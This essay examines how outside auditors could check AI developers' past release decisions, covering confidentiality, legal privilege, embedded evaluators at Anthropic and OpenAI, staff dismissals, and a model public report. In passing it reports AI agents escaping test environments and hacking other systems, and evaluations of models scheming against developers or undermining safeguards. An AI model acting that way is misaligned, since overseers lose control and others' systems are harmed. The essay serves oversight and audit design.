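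The best arrangement is probably for each team member to write down a private estimate for the same model before the team discusses it. The auditor can use the individual scores for feedback and weighting, while the company publishes the team's score and doesn't tie anyone's pay to either score.

Punishing people for estimates that turn out badly would mostly punish bad luck. If ten engineers each assess five models and correctly put the risk of each at 5%, about two of the ten will have a failure on their record. Punishing those two would lead the others to leave their doubts out of the file. Audits depend on people volunteering awkward facts, as OpenAI's researchers did in their forecasting study.

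The case for personal accountability is much stronger for executives who approve releases. If reviews never blame anyone, an executive can approve a release despite an estimated 20% chance of an incident, call the resulting incident a lesson for the whole organisation, and then override the next estimate in the same way.

A sensible rule is to hold people responsible for conduct that an auditor could identify without knowing the outcome. Deleting a dissent, rerunning a failed test until it passes, and releasing a model above the limit without written reasons would count, even if no harm followed. An estimate that proved badly wrong would not count, provided the file contains the evidence and the objections.

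This rule doesn't catch a manager who sincerely talks himself into a low estimate, as some of NASA's managers may have done, because he hides nothing and breaks no procedure. The multiplier offsets some of his error. If his estimates stay too low over many releases, the company should have someone else make them, whether he was biased or just bad at estimating.

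## Confidentiality, legal exposure and access for outside auditors

To check a release decision, an auditor needs drafts, dissents, test results and usage logs that a developer would never publish. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret, but each reason justifies withholding a document only from particular people, and often only for a limited time. For example, privacy justifies withholding customers' conversations from an auditor, but not the number of conversations that led to a serious incident.

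### Reasons for secrecy and their remedies

Usage logs contain private information, such as medical questions and business plans, but an auditor rarely needs to read them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data with a tool that protects users' privacy, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. An auditor could similarly write the instructions for an incident search and receive only the counts. The weakness is that the company runs the search, so the auditor should plant known cases in the logs and check that the search finds them.

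Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the evidence that matters most to an audit may also be what a rival most wants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

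A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, since the danger of helping rivals is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public but not from people who promise to keep it confidential. Anthropic could still reply that each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

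Leaks are a reasonable worry. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through part of its systems that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. In February, METR (2026) described its usual precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest going further with the most sensitive material, by showing it to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises, or by having an AI system summarise it for them.

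Redactions can also make the public estimate differ from the one the company actually made. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. Doubling is one of Anthropic's thresholds, so an outsider who scored the public wording would be scoring a more confident forecast than the company had made. A developer should be able to redact evidence, but not the estimate or how confident its staff were in it.

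Most details that would help an attacker can be published after a delay. An auditor can report immediately that a filter failed in four of eight attacks, and describe the attacks once the developer has fixed the filter. The terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors provide for disclosure periods of this kind. Some details, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, should never be published, and only specialists with clearance should see them.

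Competition law prohibits rivals from coordinating their prices or output, and exchanging confidential plans can be evidence that they did so. It would be risky for OpenAI and Anthropic to compare next quarter's launch dates, but much less risky for them to jointly count last year's incidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that developers find it very hard, legally and socially, to share detailed information privately, and that they mainly learn about each other's work from what they publish.

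A sensible starting point for a private pool is a rule of thumb that the American antitrust agencies wrote for health care in 1996. Under that rule, an outside party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees anything.

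### What a court could see

Suppose a review records that staff put the risk of a serious incident at 20%, four times the company's limit, and that an executive approved the release anyway. If someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the company, the review would be very strong evidence for the hospital.

Shareholders can also sue. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If a company calls a risk "very low" in such a document but knows that there have been four times as many incidents as its staff predicted, it would have to consider whether to disclose this.

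Companies often hope that legal privilege will keep a candid review out of court. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981). If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a filter was off for eleven months, the other side generally can't demand the lawyer's notes, but it can ask the engineer whether the filter was off.

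A separate rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, but not reports the company would have written anyway. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm commission an investigation by a security company. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned a very similar one even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. An audit that a developer carries out every six months is even more clearly ordinary business, so copying a lawyer into the emails would probably not protect it.

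Some companies have asked courts to recognise a legal privilege for self-criticism. In *Dowling* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply one to routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have many reasons to look for hazards.

Privilege is also hard to reconcile with an outside audit, because a company usually loses it for any document it shows to an outsider. A developer that sent all its reviews through lawyers could keep its auditors from seeing or publishing much of what they needed. Auditors should therefore report how many documents a company withheld as privileged.

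Hospitals have a better arrangement under a 2005 federal law. They can send their analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations, and courts generally can't obtain those analyses. The original patient records stay available, so someone who has been harmed can still prove what happened. AI developers have no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith auditing, as long as the auditors follow established practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. Copying the hospital rule would be a reasonable way to do this. Courts could obtain test results and logs, but generally not the auditors' analysis.

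### Who could do the audit

The table compares an internal audit, two sets of embedded assessors, the auditors promised under the White House accord, a regulator and a pooled industry body.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Auditors work for the company | The company decides | If the company wants |
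| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | METR takes no payment | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Some recent risk reports |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed separately for each project | Varies; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff | Assessors publish; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Past records, but not past forecasts |
| White House accord auditors | Depends on the contract | The company chooses the auditor | Depends on the contract | No announced requirement |
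| European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Public authority | The Commission decides, but must protect trade secrets | Can investigate models already on the market |
| Pooled industry body | Whatever members agree to send | Depends on who pays for and runs it | Combined results | Yes, if members kept their estimates |

An internal audit is the easiest kind to set up, but many developers haven't promised one. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 safety frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors. Researchers with no inside access can test public models or replay public conversations, but they are likely to notice only large problems.

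Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

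These terms are good, but METR's November assessment didn't follow them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, and it redacted heavily. The next few reports should show whether readers see more of the evidence under the narrower categories.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive. The terms differ between the four organisations:

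- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but that Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
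- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitors.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The limit on publication is serious because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that OpenAI hadn't released.

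Even with METR's position at Anthropic, outsiders still rely partly on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. When they wrote in January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the lowest level.

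The companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same weakness, which is why Brundage and colleagues want a separate body that can remove an auditor's accreditation.

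The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A developer can't refuse the Commission access as it could METR. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes tests of unreleased models.

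The closest thing to a pooled body so far is one evaluator working with several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered a month of risk at the four companies and did not include their records of release decisions.

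### Whether anyone is checking past decisions

None of these arrangements yet requires a developer to compare a series of past estimates with what happened. Most of the assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* cover one or two models, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports look back a few months. In its May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the section's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the release, including METR's own tests. This is close to a retrospective audit of one claim. A full audit would need to cover many claims, with a probability for each.

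Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. Transluce will see transcripts from earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Both will therefore have some of the material needed to check the forecasts OpenAI made before its release decisions, but their task is only to assess models and tests.

The Commission may also investigate past incidents. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Investigators could learn what staff expected beforehand, but they would be looking only at cases that went wrong. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the law.

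Cotra thinks it is too early to put so much effort into verification, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. She is right that the claims are imprecise, but that is a reason to start auditing. If an auditor reports that 30 of a company's 40 risk claims were too vague to score, the company will find it harder to make such vague claims again.

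### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

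The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have had a rule about what staff could send to METR, and may also have enforced it more strictly against critics. An independent reviewer would need to see the messages, the rules in force when the researchers sent them, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

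In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. An auditor could look for it by counting staff objections in the frozen files. If the average fell from six per release decision before October to two afterwards, that would be consistent with the researchers' fear, though the later models might have given staff less to object to.

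OpenAI's written policy encourages employees to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. California's AI safety law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. Nonprofit evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who talks to one depends mainly on the company's permission.

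Under the terms of Apollo's pilot, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule stops an assessor from publishing one person's mistake as fact. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what an employee said, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. Assessors should look for a document that shows the same thing before they ask. Developers should also tell staff in writing, before an audit starts, what they may discuss with the auditors.

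### How drug companies published their failures

Records of a drug company's failed projects reveal which diseases it was working on, what its chemists tried and how much money it wasted. AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer are rivals, but they nevertheless combined such records for *An analysis of the attrition of drug candidates from four major pharmaceutical companies* (Waring et al., 2015). The data covered 812 oral drug candidates from 2000 to 2010 and included the reasons for stopping the ones that failed.

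The companies wanted to know whether a compound's physical and chemical properties, such as how readily it dissolves in fat, affected its chance of failing. Earlier studies had been inconclusive because no single company had enough data. The combined records showed a previously unknown link between these properties and safety failures in clinical trials. They also suggested that controlling the properties more tightly would do little to reduce failures, which was unwelcome to companies that had hoped otherwise.

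Three features made publication easier. The paper reported patterns across hundreds of compounds instead of a history of each one. At least four years had passed since the companies chose the last of them, so much of the commercial value had gone. And the data were pooled, so readers didn't see one company's failures in isolation. The companies also used aggregation and delay in their own reviews. AstraZeneca waited until 2014 to report on its projects from 2005 to 2010, and Pfizer published results for 44 programmes as a group.

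AI developers could copy most of this, with a shorter delay. If the auditor stops counting newly discovered incidents 360 days after a decision and publishes its report three months later, the report would come out about 15 months after the decision. By then the developer will usually have replaced the model and repaired the faults, but the same people may still be making its risk estimates.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve. If five developers report eight serious incidents between them, a developer that had four knows the others had the rest. Journalists could match some incidents to news stories. The pool could publish the total and the number of developers that had more than twice as many incidents as they had predicted, and send each developer its own results privately.

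Waring and colleagues studied why failures happened but did not measure how accurate the companies' forecasts were, so an AI pool would have to collect estimates as well as outcomes. Each developer should also publish a short report of its own, because a pooled total can hide one developer's bad record.

### A minimum public report

The report could fit on one page. Here is an example for a hypothetical developer.

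| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Period | Decisions made in 2026; incidents within 180 days that someone discovered within 360 |
| Number of decisions | 30: 24 releases, four delays and two refusals, including decisions about internal use |
| Share scorable | 20 of the 24 releases (83%); the other four had no usable estimate |
| Expected serious incidents | 1.0 across the 20 scorable releases |
| Observed serious incidents | 4 across the same releases, plus 1 among the other four |
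| Estimated detection rate | 50% |
| Redactions | 9, all by the developer: 5 for trade secrets, 3 to prevent misuse, 1 for privacy |
| Effect of the redactions | 2 removed evidence that the auditor considered important |

These figures don't identify any user, reveal how to train a model or help anyone attack one. A reader can still learn from them that the staff expected one serious incident but recorded four, and that the true number was probably closer to eight because monitoring detects only half. The report should also define a serious incident.

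The auditor, not the developer, should compile the report and state who paid for the audit, who approved the auditors and what access the company refused. For each redaction, the report should name the department that asked for it and give the reason. The number of redactions isn't enough, because nine redactions could hide customers' names or the most important test results. METR's reviews offer a better model. In one, METR noted that it had seen five passages missing from the public version of a risk report, and its November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

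Publishing the figures carries some legal risk. A lawyer for someone harmed by the model would quote the line showing one expected incident and four observed. But a listed company that knows its incident estimates have been too low may also take a risk if it tells investors that its models are safe without disclosing this.

The report is worth publishing even if the developer can fill in very little of it. If only three of the developer's 24 releases had an estimate that anyone could score, customers and regulators should know that. A second report a year later would show whether the developer had started writing its estimates down.
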